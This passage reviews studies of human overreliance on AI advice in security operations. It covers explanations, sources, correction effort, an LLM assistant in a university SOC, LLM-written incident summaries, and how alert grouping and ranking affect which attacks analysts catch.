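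The highlighted path made no clear difference to how often people accepted wrong suggestions on small and medium mazes. It reduced overreliance on the largest mazes, where solving the puzzle alone was hard but following a line was still easy. People who saw written directions ("left, up, right") accepted more wrong suggestions than those who saw the line, and about as many as those who saw no explanation. In an experiment with 114 people on the largest mazes, participants accepted fewer wrong suggestions when a correct answer earned 50 cents than when it earned one cent.

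In a small exploratory test, the researchers coloured the path blue from the point where it crossed a wall. The 15 people who saw this version accepted no wrong suggestions. However, a program that can colour the illegal part of a path could also reject the path on its own. The mazes also made mistakes easier to spot, because every wrong explanation contained a visible one. An AI's account of a security alert can be wrong without any step looking impossible.

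### Which verdicts an explanation can prove

Fok and Weld (2023) argue in *In Search of Verifiability* that explanations help people make decisions only to the extent that they let people verify the AI's answer. Their review covers 29 decision tasks from earlier experiments. In five, the explanation allowed verification, and in all five the person and the AI together did better than either alone. This happened in only three of the other 24 tasks, and in those three people did just as well with just the AI's answer and a confidence score. However, Fok and Weld decided which explanations allowed verification after the results were public, so the review is not an independent test of their theory.

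Most of the 24 unsuccessful explanations showed feature importance, meaning how much each input influenced the AI. Security tools use similar methods. Two common ones, SHAP and LIME, might show that an unusual port and a large data transfer raised an alert's score. An analyst can then see why the score is high, but not whether the transfer was an attack or a scheduled backup. Ndichu and colleagues also report that explanations often don't match the concepts analysts work with, and that poor integration with existing tools is a persistent barrier. They suggest that LLMs could translate such output into analysts' language. That would make it easier to read, but not necessarily easier to verify.

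Some answers are also easier to prove than others. Fok and Weld point out that a valid path proves a maze has a way out, but an invalid path does not prove that it has none. Security verdicts have a similar asymmetry. One log entry showing that a laptop sent passwords to a known criminal server can be strong evidence for a "malicious" verdict. A "benign" verdict is just as easy to check when it is based on a positive fact, such as an asset database entry identifying the company's own vulnerability scanner. But when the verdict is "benign" because the AI found nothing suspicious, the analyst can confirm it only by searching again. Explanations may therefore help least with the verdicts that are most likely to be missed attacks.

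### Persuasive prose and clickable sources

An explanation can also make the AI seem more reliable even when nobody checks it. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023), 80 people recruited online judged whether claims were true or false with no help, with passages from Wikipedia, or with an explanation by ChatGPT that included its verdict. Accuracy was 59% with no help, 73% with passages and 74% with explanations. People took about one minute per claim with explanations and two and a half minutes with passages.

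The averages hid a large difference between right and wrong explanations:

| Help available | Accuracy when ChatGPT was right | Accuracy when ChatGPT was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61% | 49% |
| Wikipedia passages | 79% | 54% |
| ChatGPT's explanation | 87% | 35% |

Participants spent about as long on claims with wrong explanations as on those with correct ones, so they do not seem to have noticed a problem and slowed down. Si and colleagues also showed people ChatGPT's arguments for and against each claim side by side. This reduced overreliance, but people were no more accurate than those who read only the passages. People who saw both the passages and an explanation were no more accurate than those who read only the passages, either.

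The comparison is flawed because people who read only the passages never saw the AI's verdict, which alone could have misled the others. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, avoided this problem by showing everyone an AI's answer. Their 308 participants answered hard factual questions, and the AI's answer came with an explanation, three clickable sources, both or neither.

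| Shown with the AI's answer | Agreed when it was right | Agreed when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67% | 78% |
| Explanation | 78% | 83% |
| Sources | 73% | 68% |
| Explanation and sources | 80% | 77% |

Kim and colleagues found that explanations made people agree more often with the AI's answers, whether right or wrong. Sources increased agreement with right answers and reduced it with wrong ones, but adding an explanation undid most of that reduction. The high rates of agreement with wrong answers are not all due to overreliance, since the researchers deliberately chose questions that most people get wrong on their own.

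Of the 308 participants, 189 never clicked on a source. When the AI was wrong, people who opened a source gave the right answer only 37% of the time, though this was higher than the 24% for those who had sources but didn't open them. People who click may be more careful to begin with, so opening a source may not explain the whole difference. In a SOC, a link to the exact log entry would probably help more than a link to a search page with hundreds of results.

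Kim and colleagues also found that some wrong explanations contradicted themselves. One response contained the claim that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, or about half. People could spot such contradictions from the text on the screen, yet they still agreed with 70% of the wrong answers whose explanations contained them, compared with 83% of those whose explanations were consistent.

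People who can check an AI's answer do not always check it thoroughly. In *The Decision to Verify* (2026), 87% of participants used at least one fact-checking tool while working with a chatbot, but overreliance remained. Some treated a single agreeing source as enough, and others checked the chatbot's answer by asking the same chatbot. Reminding people that AI makes mistakes is not much of a substitute for checking. The review *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) cites a study in which a general warning did not change how much people followed diagnostic advice.

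### The effort of rejecting the AI

Disagreeing with an AI can take effort even after someone has found its mistake. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites an experiment with 2,784 participants as evidence that people correct an AI less often when corrections take extra work. In this experiment, reported in *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), people recruited online reviewed greenhouse gas emissions figures that an AI had supposedly copied from company reports. The table from the report was on the same screen. Half of the participants only had to mark a figure as wrong, while the other half also had to enter the right one.

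People who had to enter a correction rejected fewer figures, both wrong and right, so their overall accuracy was no lower. It was 68%, compared with 66% for the other group, and a fuller statistical analysis found no difference. In signal detection terms, the extra work seems to have made people more reluctant to report errors but no worse at recognising them.

A SOC could accidentally create the same reluctance if analysts can accept a "benign" verdict with one click but have to complete a form to escalate the alert. Beck and colleagues suggest having one group judge the AI's output and another make the corrections. In a SOC, the analyst might escalate with one click and leave the form to software or a colleague.

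The experiment varied the effort needed to correct an answer, not to check it, so it is only indirect evidence for the account by Vasconcelos and colleagues. Its results for different types of error are more relevant. When participants could find an error by comparing the figure with the table, they usually caught it: 82% of figures with wrong digits and about 77% of those taken from the wrong year or category. They caught only 31% of errors that required an understanding of the reporting rules, so evidence on the screen is of limited use to someone who doesn't know how to interpret it.

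Beck and colleagues found no benefit from offering a £0.75 bonus to the most accurate tenth of participants. Most participants could expect no bonus, whereas those in the maze experiment earned money for every correct answer, which may explain why the two results seem to conflict. Participants with more favourable attitudes to AI missed more of its errors, but fewer than half of the participants had completed the attitude survey, and people who like AI may differ from sceptics in other ways.

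Nearly all of these experiments used members of the public. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found much weaker evidence of automation bias, or none, in studies where experts did tasks from their own work. It suggests that many online participants have little incentive to review the AI's advice properly. But expertise does not fully prevent automation bias, as the professional analysts in Microsoft's phishing trial showed.

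### Four explanation styles for security alerts

Rajhans (2025), in *Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces*, compared explanation styles in a simulated SOC dashboard. Rajhans works for the security company Palo Alto Networks. The 24 participants, 12 security analysts and 12 graduate students with a background in IT security, each classified 16 alerts as a real threat, a benign anomaly or a false positive. They saw four alerts with each style:

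- Confidence bars showed the AI's confidence on a continuous scale.
- Written rationales gave an observation, the reasoning and a conclusion in two or three sentences.
- Counterfactuals described what would have changed the AI's recommendation, such as the source address not being on a list of known threats. Some had sliders for trying out other values.
- The hybrid showed a confidence bar, with a written rationale that participants could open if they wanted it.

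| | Confidence bars | Written rationales | Counterfactuals | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions | 65% | 71% | 78% | 82% |
| Average time per alert | 18.4 seconds | 16.7 seconds | 21.2 seconds | 19.1 seconds |
| Workload (0–100) | 37.5 | 42.1 | 58.3 | 49.6 |
| Decisions reversed after reading | 12% | 18% | 19% | 23% |
| Trust score (0–100) | 54.2 | 62.7 | 71.4 | 77.9 |

The counterfactuals fit quite well with the view that overreliance depends on how much effort checking takes. They give analysts a fact to look up, such as whether the address is on the threat list, but they took the most time and effort. Rajhans concludes that interfaces should show a little information first and let analysts open more. This design is reasonable, but the experiment supports it only weakly.

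With four alerts per style, each percentage is based on 96 decisions. The gap between the hybrid and the counterfactuals is about four decisions, and Rajhans did not find it significant. The larger gaps are less certain than the published statistics suggest. Rajhans reports an F value of 18.4 for accuracy, well above the roughly 2.7 needed for significance. F compares the differences between the styles with the random variation in people's scores. If each answer varied independently, the averages in the table would give an F of only about 3. A value of 18 would require participants to have scored almost identically.

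Rajhans rotated the order of the styles but does not report rotating the alerts among them, so one style may have had easier alerts. Half the participants were students, and Rajhans acknowledges that the sample was small.

The study also can't show whether any explanation style reduced overreliance. It had no condition without AI and none with the AI's recommendation alone, so even the best style might have been worse than no explanation. Rajhans doesn't report separate results for alerts where the AI was wrong. If the AI was usually right, a style that persuaded everyone to agree with it would have scored highest. Rajhans describes the hybrid's reversals as justified, but doesn't report how many changed a wrong decision into a right one.

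The trust score is labelled "trust calibration", but it comes from a questionnaire about how much people trust automation. A high score means more trust, whether or not that trust is warranted. Participants could have trusted the hybrid most because it was the most helpful or the most persuasive. Rajhans observes that novices tended to accept written rationales uncritically. This agrees with the findings of Kim and colleagues, but without error rates for wrong advice, the observation is only suggestive.

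### An AI companion in a university SOC

A field study gives a better idea of what analysts want to see before they submit an AI's work under their own names. For *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, 2026), two doctoral researchers worked as tier-1 analysts in a large university's SOC for about 14 months. They built an LLM agent, the Companion, which looked up addresses, searched logs, identified the device and its owner, and drafted a report. It could read the SOC's systems but not change them. For the last four months, experienced analysts could choose to use it on real alerts. The researchers compared its drafts with the final reports on 108 tickets, the SOC's records of individual alerts. Six analysts handled these tickets, but three of them handled 100 of the 108.

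At first, the Companion reported its search results as text. Analysts were reluctant to accept them even when they were correct, and one insisted on repeating every search by hand, so the tool saved that analyst no time. The researchers then had the software open the page behind each search and attach a screenshot. Because the LLM could write only text, analysts who saw a screenshot knew that the LLM had not made up the result.

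Analysts had used the Companion on three of the 108 tickets in the four weeks before this change. The share of the SOC's tickets on which they used it rose from 1.4% in those weeks to 47.9% in the last four. Banstola and colleagues conclude that adoption depended on how quickly analysts could verify the output, as well as on its accuracy. The timing is consistent with this, but growing familiarity with the tool could also explain the rise. The researchers also revised the standard instructions during the period, and analysts wrote their own. Reports were closer to the draft when analysts used their own instructions (median similarity 98%) than when they used the original ones (70%).

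Analysts kept at least some of the screenshots on 95 of the 105 later tickets, so the screenshots were useful, but analysts may have kept them without examining them. The SOC's staff had always attached screenshots to their reports, and the Companion also saved them that chore. A genuine screenshot can also be misleading. In one case, the Companion looked up a known piece of malware that an alert mentioned only as background, then reported it as though it were on the machine. Nothing connected the two, and the analyst closed the ticket as benign. A screenshot of that search would have been genuine but irrelevant.

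Analysts accepted the Companion's evidence more readily than its judgement. They kept all or part of its text on 98 tickets (91%), its verdict on 72 (67%) and its recommendation on 74 (69%). On the other 34, they deleted the recommended action and closed the ticket with none. The verdicts compare as follows:

| Companion's verdict | Analyst: benign | Analyst: uncertain | Analyst: malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
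| Benign (38 tickets) | 38 | 0 | 0 |
| Uncertain (40 tickets) | 26 | 12 | 2 |
| Malicious (30 tickets) | 7 | 1 | 22 |

On 26 tickets, analysts deleted the uncertainty the Companion had expressed and closed the alert as benign. Fifteen alerts that they changed from uncertain to benign came from one rule, which detects a service that makes a private computer reachable from the internet. Attackers use the service to control infected machines, but students also use it for ordinary projects. Banstola and colleagues may be right that the analysts had local knowledge that the Companion lacked. But analysts who expect a student project could miss a rare attack, and once they delete the doubt from the report, a later reviewer can't tell that the Companion was uncertain.

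Banstola and colleagues interpret the changes to verdicts and the errors that analysts caught as signs that the analysts were not blindly trusting the Companion. In one case, the Companion named a suspicious web address that appeared neither in the alert nor in any search result. An analyst discovered this by asking where the address had come from. Software could look for this type of error by comparing every address in a draft with the search results.

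The study can't establish how much analysts overrelied on the Companion, because nobody independently determined the right answer for each ticket. The researchers know about only the errors that analysts noticed. Analysts agreed with all 38 "benign" verdicts, and the researchers can't tell from the records whether any of these missed an attack. The analysts had also read the Companion's draft before deciding, so their final verdicts aren't an independent check on it.

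Because use was voluntary, analysts may have chosen alerts they expected the Companion to handle well, or avoided it when they were unsure, so the 67% agreement on verdicts can't be applied to the whole queue. To measure overreliance, independent analysts would need to investigate a random sample of the tickets without seeing the Companion's drafts. Ideally, the sample would include some known attacks that the Companion had labelled benign.

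The time savings are also uncertain. The three main users estimated that the Companion saved them about 30% to 50% of their time, but the researchers had no measured times for tickets handled without it. One of the three had estimated that a routine ticket took eight minutes by hand and a complex one 20 to 30, and took a median of 20.6 minutes with the Companion. By the final two weeks, another analyst reported that they no longer worked on tickets without it. That could reflect its usefulness, growing dependence or both.

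### Errors and omissions in incident summaries

Checking an AI's draft is easier when all the evidence is in one place. Kramer, Rosique and colleagues (2025), in *Integrating Large Language Models into Security Incident Response*, studied such a task at Google, where security analysts summarise each incident after closing the investigation. The study involved 18 analysts and 50 real incidents. Gemini 1.5 Flash, an older Google model, summarised each incident from the investigators' notes.

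Fifteen analysts read the notes and compared the AI's summaries with the ones that colleagues had written at the time. They preferred the human summary in 128 of 211 comparisons (61%). They reported factual errors in the AI's summary in 89 comparisons (42%) and missing details in 73 (35%). One summary implied that software had blocked malware before it ran, when the first stage had run. Another gave the codename of an incident as the name of the malware. Others included steps that never took place, such as work with a manufacturer. Missing details were most common in malware incidents, at 62%.

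The human summaries also had gaps. Analysts praised the AI's version as more complete in 87 comparisons, but criticised the facts in a human summary in only nine. Some of the AI's omissions may have come from its instructions to write two or three sentences without technical terms. Newer models may also make far fewer errors, so the exact error rates matter less than how people dealt with the errors.

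In the next part of the study, analysts edited 75 of the AI's drafts. They reported correcting at least some factual errors in 44 (59%) and adding details to 54 (72%). The median edit changed 27% of the text. One analyst found that a draft had misidentified contractors as employees, wrongly claimed that investigators had identified one of the people affected, and given the wrong reason for closing the case. Editing a draft took an average of 250 seconds and writing from scratch took 310, but the difference was not statistically significant.

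Several analysts described the trade-off that Vasconcelos and colleagues propose. They found drafts helpful when the facts were right, but one reported that invented details made editing slower than writing from scratch. Analysts rated editing as easier than writing for 36 of the 75 drafts and harder for 13. The analysts were working on unfamiliar incidents, and some expected to spot errors faster in cases they had investigated themselves.

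Two other analysts then compared the edited drafts with the original human summaries. They preferred the edited drafts in 116 of 150 comparisons (77%) and the originals in 17 (11%). This is good evidence that people liked the edited drafts, but it doesn't show that editing caught all the errors, because Kramer and colleagues did not count the mistakes that remained. They warn that tired analysts may let some through. The comparison may also favour the edited drafts because the original writers were working on live incidents and may have had less time.

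Omissions are harder to catch than false statements because a reader can check every statement in a draft against the notes and still not notice that a fact is missing. One participant valued writing summaries because it let them confirm that the investigation had answered every question and followed every lead. An analyst who only corrects the sentences in an AI's draft may skip that check.

The problem is more serious when the AI has also investigated the alert, because the missing evidence may not be in the notes. The analyst needs to know which systems the AI searched, what period it covered and which searches returned nothing. The Companion's interface showed every search with its raw results, but Banstola and colleagues do not report how often analysts opened those results.

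## Grouping and ranking alerts

Analysts can check evidence only for the alerts they open, and in a busy SOC they can't open them all, so software combines related alerts into groups and lists the most urgent groups first. This saves a great deal of work, but it makes a single mistake more serious. An analyst who wrongly closes a group closes every alert in it, and one who never reaches the bottom of the list leaves the alerts there unexamined without making any decision about them.

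### How several alerts become one item

Suppose the PDF reader on an office laptop crashes at 9:10. At 11:40 someone creates a new user account on the laptop, and at 16:05 it sends an unusually large amount of data out of the company's network. Each event has many innocent explanations, so none of the three alerts would justify an investigation alone. Together they could mean that a malicious document infected the laptop and an attacker then stole data from it. The software could bring them to an analyst's attention in five steps:

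1. It chooses an entity, such as a machine or a user, and a time window. Here these are the laptop and one day. With a one-hour window, the three alerts would stay separate.
2. It merges duplicates. If the crash raised six identical alerts, they become one entry with a count of six.
3. It links related events. The laptop already connects these three, but a shared file or network address could also connect them to alerts on other machines.
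4. It scores the group. Suppose each type of alert adds 20 points, and the total doubles when three different types occur on one machine in a day. The group scores 120, while each alert alone would score 20.
5. It places the group in the list. A SOC can show only groups above a certain score, or show them all with the highest score first.

Analysts group related alerts by hand when software doesn't do it for them. *Forecasting Attacker Actions using Alert-driven Attack Graphs* (2024) includes a small user study in which one analyst described searching old tickets for a machine's name and then going through the logs to build a timeline. Two others recalled missing details in critical alerts because the alerts were so repetitive and numerous.

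A grouping rule that is too narrow splits an attack into pieces that each look harmless, while one that is too broad combines unrelated events. *GraphWeaver* (2024), which describes Microsoft's system for linking alerts through shared files and addresses, warns of "black hole" incidents that absorb alerts from across an entire company. *A Graph-Based Approach to Alert Contextualisation in Security Operations Centres* (2025) sets the stricter goal that all alerts in a group should belong to the same phase of an attack.

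### Testing risk-based alerting

The scoring in the laptop example is a simple form of risk-based alerting, a method that dates from 2018 and is popular among users of Splunk, a widely used SIEM. Some SOCs have reported large benefits, including an 80% cut in alerts, but these were anecdotes. Uetz, Bönninghausen and colleagues (2026), in *Can Risk-Based Alerting Mitigate Cybersecurity Alert Fatigue?*, carried out the first systematic evaluation. They reduced the method to five hypotheses about which alerts are more likely to be part of an attack:

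- Rule level: the author of the detection rule rated it as severe.
- Accumulation: many alerts affect the same machine within a short time.
- Variety: several different types of alert affect the same machine within a short time.
- Rarity: this type of alert seldom occurs.
- Aperiodicity: the alert does not recur on a regular schedule, as one caused by a nightly maintenance job would.

The researchers turned each hypothesis into a score between 0 and 1 and tested the scores on eight sets of alerts with known answers. Each set contained between 170 and 23,116 alerts, and the share that came from attacks ranged from 0.5% to 98%. One set came from a real company's servers, where the researchers staged an attack. The other seven came from test networks with simulated users.

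Uetz and colleagues measured each ranking's quality by its AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This curve plots recall against the false-positive rate as the escalation threshold loosens. The AUROC equals the chance that a randomly chosen attack alert scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, with ties counting as half. A perfect ranking has an AUROC of 1, and a random one has 0.5.

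For example, suppose two attack alerts score 90 and 40, and three harmless alerts score 70, 30 and 10. There are six ways to pair an attack alert with a harmless one. The attack alert scores higher in five of them, so the AUROC is 5 ÷ 6, or about 0.83.

| Ranking method | Average AUROC over eight datasets |
|---|---|
| Rule level (severity) alone | 0.72 |
| Accumulation alone, one-minute window | 0.81 |
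| Variety alone, one-hour window | 0.87 |
| Rarity alone, one-day window | 0.48 |
| Aperiodicity alone, one-day window | 0.57 |
| Weighted combination of all five | 0.92 |

For each dataset, the researchers set the combination's weights using only the other seven, so the 0.92 does not come from fitting the weights to the test data. On the real company's alerts, ranking by severity was no better than chance, while the combination was almost perfect. Neither rarity nor aperiodicity alone was significantly better than chance. Attack alerts are not always rare, and in one of these datasets they made up 98% of the total.

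An AUROC of 0.92 can still leave an analyst with a lot to read. In a queue with 10,000 harmless alerts, about 800 would rank above the average attack alert, compared with about 2,800 at an AUROC of 0.72. Neither ranking is much help to an analyst who can open only 200 alerts, unless the attack alerts cluster at the very top.

Uetz and colleagues therefore also examined the top 10% of the list for the two datasets with the rarest attacks. The combination put 43 of the 44 attack alerts there in the first dataset and 50 of 51 in the second, compared with about 29 and eight when ranking by severity. However, the top 10% of the first dataset contained about 919 alerts, so fewer than 5% of them were attack alerts. Attacks are also far rarer in most SOC queues than in either dataset.

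The combination performs best when it scores an alert using alerts from both before and after it, so a one-hour window means a delay of about 30 minutes. With only earlier alerts, its average AUROC fell to 0.75, barely above that of severity. An attacker who knows the method could also spread the steps of an attack over a period longer than the window, although a single step often triggers several rules at once.

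No analysts took part in the evaluation. Uetz and colleagues assume that analysts work down the list from the top and spend the same time on each alert. They acknowledge that analysts might distrust the ranking and keep checking low-priority alerts, which would reduce the time it saves. Analysts could also trust the ranking too much and treat a low position as evidence that an alert is harmless.

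### How Microsoft orders its queue

Microsoft has published some evidence of how analysts behave with a ranked list, but it is describing its own product. *Adaptive Incident Prioritization for Security Operations at Scale* (Freitas, Gharib and Magenheim, 2026) describes the system that ranks incidents, Microsoft's term for alert groups, for tens of thousands of customers of its Defender security software. The system rates how urgently someone should look at an incident, not whether the incident is a real attack.

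The system breaks each incident into components, such as the detector that raised an alert, its severity, the attack technique involved and whether a critical machine is affected. It then adds up a score:

incident score = sum over all components of m × log[(N + 1) ÷ (n + 1)] × f

N is the number of incidents in the past 30 days, and n is the number that contained the component, so rare components count for more. The multiplier m, between 0.1 and 2, lets Microsoft's security researchers adjust a component's weight using their own knowledge, mostly to reduce the weight of noisy components. f rises as a component recurs within the incident, but it levels off and never exceeds 3. In an incident of average size, one occurrence gives an f of 1 and ten give 2.5.

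With natural logarithms and an m of 1, a component found in one incident in 1,000 adds about 6.9 points. One found in half of all incidents adds 0.7, and ten repeats would raise that to only 1.7. A noisy detector therefore can't push an incident to the top just by firing many times.

The screen shows the components that added the most points to an incident's score. These are the actual terms of the sum, so they accurately explain the incident's position. All 17 customers who answered a survey said the components helped them understand the score. Ten agreed that the scores reflected priority, six partly agreed and one disagreed.

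Freitas and colleagues also asked security experts to pick the most urgent incidents in the queues of 1,000 organisations, without seeing the system's ranking. On average, 92.8% of the system's top ten matched the experts' top ten, compared with 52.1% for sorting by severity and 13.7% for sorting by newest first. Without the researchers' multipliers, the match was 79.3%. Some of the agreement could come from the experts and the people who set the multipliers having similar opinions about what is urgent. The test did not measure how many attacks the ranking helped anyone catch.

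The company examined 473,000 daily queues to see which incidents analysts opened. For each queue, it compared the system's top ten with the ten incidents that severity ordering would have put first. Analysts viewed alert details 17.5% more often for the system's ten, and the share of incidents they looked into was 5.8% higher. The two lists overlapped by about 80%. Where they differed, analysts were 56% more likely to look into the system's choices.

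But analysts saw only the system's order, with its ten choices at the top of the screen and the incidents that only a severity ranking would have included further down. If analysts opened 50% of the incidents in the top ten and 32% of those below, regardless of what the incidents contained, the system's choices would have a 56% higher rate even if they were no more urgent. Freitas and colleagues acknowledge that position affects the figures and do not present them as proof that analysts became more productive.

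Randomly assigning half of the organisations to each order would separate the quality of the ranking from the effect of position. Order can matter a great deal. In Microsoft's phishing trial, Bono attributed 83% of the estimated productivity gain to how the AI organised the queue.

### Items that nobody opens

Analysts rarely re-sort a ranked alert queue. In 354,403 sessions with Microsoft's ranked queue, users kept the default order 97.4% of the time. They may have trusted the ranking or just not bothered to change it. Either way, an attack that the system ranks too low will probably stay low in the queue.

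A low rank has much the same effect as a "benign" verdict. Freitas and colleagues cite earlier work in which large organisations received up to 232 incidents a day and never resolved 51% of them. If analysts at an organisation with 232 incidents a day worked strictly from the top, they would leave about 118 uninvestigated each day.

This kind of overreliance is even harder to detect than a wrong closure, because an unopened incident leaves no decision for a colleague to review. A SOC that audits only its closed alerts will never count that incident as an error. Nobody learns what the low-ranked incidents contained, so the SOC also gets no feedback on the ranking.

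### One decision for 40 alerts

Grouping creates a different risk. In a hypothetical case, a company's vulnerability scanner triggers 40 alerts overnight, and the software groups them because they share a source address. The AI labels the group "benign", and the asset database confirms that the machine is the company's own scanner. That explains 39 of the alerts, but an attacker caused the other one by taking control of the scanner and using it to log in to a file server.

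An analyst who had to judge all 40 alerts separately would make a decision about the login. When the alerts are grouped, the analyst can close them all, including the login, with one click. A careful analyst might open a few alerts before closing the group, but how they choose those alerts matters more than how carefully they read them.

Suppose the analyst opens five of the 40 alerts at random. The chance that the login is among them is 5 ÷ 40, or 12.5%. A 90% chance of finding it would require opening 36 alerts, so grouping would save little work. Random samples work better when an attack produces several alerts. If four of the 40 alerts came from the attack, five random alerts would include at least one of them 43% of the time, and if eight did, 69% of the time.

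A clean sample can also reassure analysts more than it should. Suppose one group in ten like this contains a single attack alert. If an analyst opens five alerts and finds them all harmless, the chance that the group contains an attack falls only from 10% to about 9%.

The analyst could instead open the five alerts that differ most from the rest, such as those with an unusual type, time or destination. Here the login is the only alert of its type, so it would come first and the analyst would need to open only one alert. In general, opening these five is better than opening five at random if they have more than a 12.5% chance of including the attack.

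That depends on what the attacker does and what the software compares. If the attacker had used the scanner only to probe one extra machine in the usual way, the alert might look just like the other 39. The five oddest alerts could then all be harmless, such as alerts from a scan that restarted. A random sample of five would still have a 12.5% chance of including the attack. An analyst could combine the methods by opening the three oddest alerts and two random ones from the rest. If the attack was not among the three, the random pair would have about a 5% chance of including it.

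### How often groups are mixed

These risks matter only if some groups contain both harmless alerts and attacks. In *Exploiting Time and Subject Locality for Fast, Efficient, and Understandable Alert Triage*, Kavaler, Hudson and Bierma found very few such groups at Sandia National Laboratories, a US government research centre. They replayed about 611,000 alerts that analysts had closed or escalated. Each group contained alerts from a single run of one filter, and only 0.0319% of groups had mixed labels.

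Kavaler and colleagues used this to propose a shortcut in which an analyst labels a sample of each group and software extends the label to the rest. They compared three rules for extending the label. One copied the label of a random alert from the sample, and another escalated the whole group if the analyst had escalated anything in the sample. The most successful rule sent the whole group back to the analyst if the sample contained both labels. With a sample of 1% of each group, this rule would have cut the labelling work by 92% while preserving 99.1% of the escalations.

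The remaining 0.9% comes to about 270 alerts that analysts had escalated and the shortcut would have closed. All the errors came from mixed groups. The rule for catching these groups can't catch one with 100 or fewer alerts, because 1% of the group rounds up to a single alert, and one alert can't reveal a mixture. In the group of 40, the analyst would open one alert and have a 2.5% chance of choosing the login.

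The replay also treated the analysts' past decisions as correct. If the analysts had tended to give every alert in a group the same label, groups would look more uniform than they were, and the errors that grouping encourages would not appear in the data. Kavaler and colleagues caution that other organisations may have more mixed groups. They did not test how analysts would behave with the shortcut.

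### What a group header should show

Analysts usually see a group's one-line header before its alerts, and the score in that header can hide a high-scoring alert. In the scanner example, suppose the AI gives 39 alerts a 1% chance of being part of an attack and gives the login a 60% chance. The average is about 2.5%, so a SOC with a 9% escalation threshold would close the group if it used the average score but investigate it if it used the highest.

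Even the highest alert score in a group can understate the chance that the group contains an attack. Suppose each of the 40 alerts in a group has a 1% chance of being part of an attack. If the alerts are independent, the chance that at least one is part of an attack is 1 − 0.99⁴⁰, or about 33%. If they all have the same cause, so that either all or none are part of an attack, the chance is still 1%. Real groups fall between these two cases, and a SOC can find out where only by calibrating its scores on whole groups where it is known whether there was an attack.

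The header could therefore include more than a verdict and a single score:

| Part of the header | Scanner example | Mistake it could prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Reason for grouping | Same source address, 01:00 to 05:00 | Assuming that all the alerts have the same cause |
| Count by type | 39 port scans, 1 login | Reading "40 alerts" as 40 copies of one event |
| Spread of scores | 39 alerts at 1%, 1 at 60% | Trusting a low average |
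| Odd members | Login to a file server at 03:12 | Opening only typical alerts |
| Alerts opened so far | 1 of 40 | Mistaking a closed group for a checked one |

Analysts care why alerts are grouped. In *Developing Visualisations to Enhance an Insider Threat Product* (2021), a case study at an organisation with about 130,000 alerts a month, analysts saw a display of alert clusters but no explanation of how the software had formed them. One analyst could not see much use for the display "without a lot more explanation of why clustering happens". For ranked lists, Uetz and colleagues similarly suggest showing the separate scores for severity, variety and the other hypotheses beside the total.

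Analysts should be able to remove one alert from a group and escalate it without reopening the others. If a new alert joins a group after an analyst has closed it, the group should return to the queue, because the analyst's decision did not cover the new evidence. These recommendations follow from the arithmetic and from how groups work, but still need testing with analysts.

### Experiments with security analysts

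No published experiment seems to have compared how security analysts judge the same alerts in grouped and ungrouped lists, with an attack hidden inside a group. Such a test would directly measure how often a group verdict leads people to close an attack they would have caught in an ungrouped list. The closest studies changed how information was arranged, but people still made one decision per alert.

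Rasmussen, Ehrlich and colleagues tested 18 professional analysts in 2010 for *Nimble Cybersecurity Incident Management through Visualization and Defensible Recommendations*. Each analyst chose a category and priority for 24 alerts, with about two minutes for each alert. The alerts had an average of 107 network events each. The analysts saw these events in a table for half of the alerts, and in a diagram that combined machines with the same pattern of communication for the other half.

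The analysts' answers matched the SOC's original decisions 31% of the time with the diagram and 26% with the table, a difference that was not statistically significant at the 5% level. In the second half of the session, the gap widened to 35% against 20%, which was significant. The scores were low partly because the analysts lacked much of their usual information and had 11 categories to choose from. They were still highly confident with both displays.

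Some of the analysts' comments support showing odd members. One analyst found that "strays", events that didn't fit the main cluster, were much quicker to see in the diagram than in the table. Another found that the diagram's layout could mislead at first glance. The diagram also left out the timing of events, which some analysts needed. Several felt more in control with a table they could sort themselves.

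A US Army Research Laboratory study also found mixed results. In *Results and Lessons Learned from a User Study of Display Effectiveness*, Garneau, Erbacher and colleagues asked 24 experienced analysts to find intrusion attempts in made-up data, using a table and two graphical displays. The analysts preferred the table, but they were slightly faster and about as accurate with a diagram of connected points.

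The clearest benefit comes from an experiment that linked evidence to each alert without merging alerts. In *Coordinated Displays to Assist Cyber Defenders* (Vieane, Funke and colleagues, 2016), 46 people with no security experience judged 45 alerts in a simulated Air Force network, and two were excluded for failing an attention check. When people in one group selected an alert, the display showed its description and highlighted network traffic from around the same time and any relevant machines. The other group had to search for all of this by hand.

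Linking the evidence cut the average task time from 86 minutes to 44. The median participant also caught 9.5 of the ten main threats instead of 8.5, and recognised harmless alerts equally well. Linked evidence could give a SOC much of the convenience of grouping while keeping a separate decision for each alert. Experienced analysts would probably gain less, as Vieane and colleagues point out. The task also required only 45 separate decisions, which is far more manageable than several thousand.

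### Lessons from industrial control rooms

Operators of pipelines, refineries and power plants also face floods of alarms. *Empirically evaluating and developing alarm rate standards* (Uhack, 2010) compared listing alarms by time with listing them by category, using 39 volunteers who ran a simulated pipeline. The volunteers acknowledged and responded to alarms significantly faster when the alarms were listed by category.

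Grouping alarms by priority helped the student volunteers when they were busy. Chemical Processing's *How Many Alarms Can an Operator Handle?* reports that response times were about the same at every rate up to ten alarms in ten minutes. At 20 alarms, performance was about 40% better with the grouped list, according to Automation World's *Consortium Reports New Findings on Alarm Rates* (2010). But the volunteers responded faster to important alarms by neglecting minor ones. In a SOC, such neglect would be harmful if the software had wrongly given an attack a low priority.

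The advantage was smaller for professionals. *Performance of control room operators in alarm management* (Buddaraju, 2011) tested 25 pipeline and refinery operators and found no significant difference in response time between the two lists, although the averages favoured the grouped one. The professionals also had a more realistic mix of alarms, with only 5% at high priority, so grouping by priority may have helped less. *Effect of different alarm interfaces on controller response* (Datta, 2014), a later experiment with 31 participants, again found significant differences in speed and accuracy, with the best results from a revised version of the grouped list.

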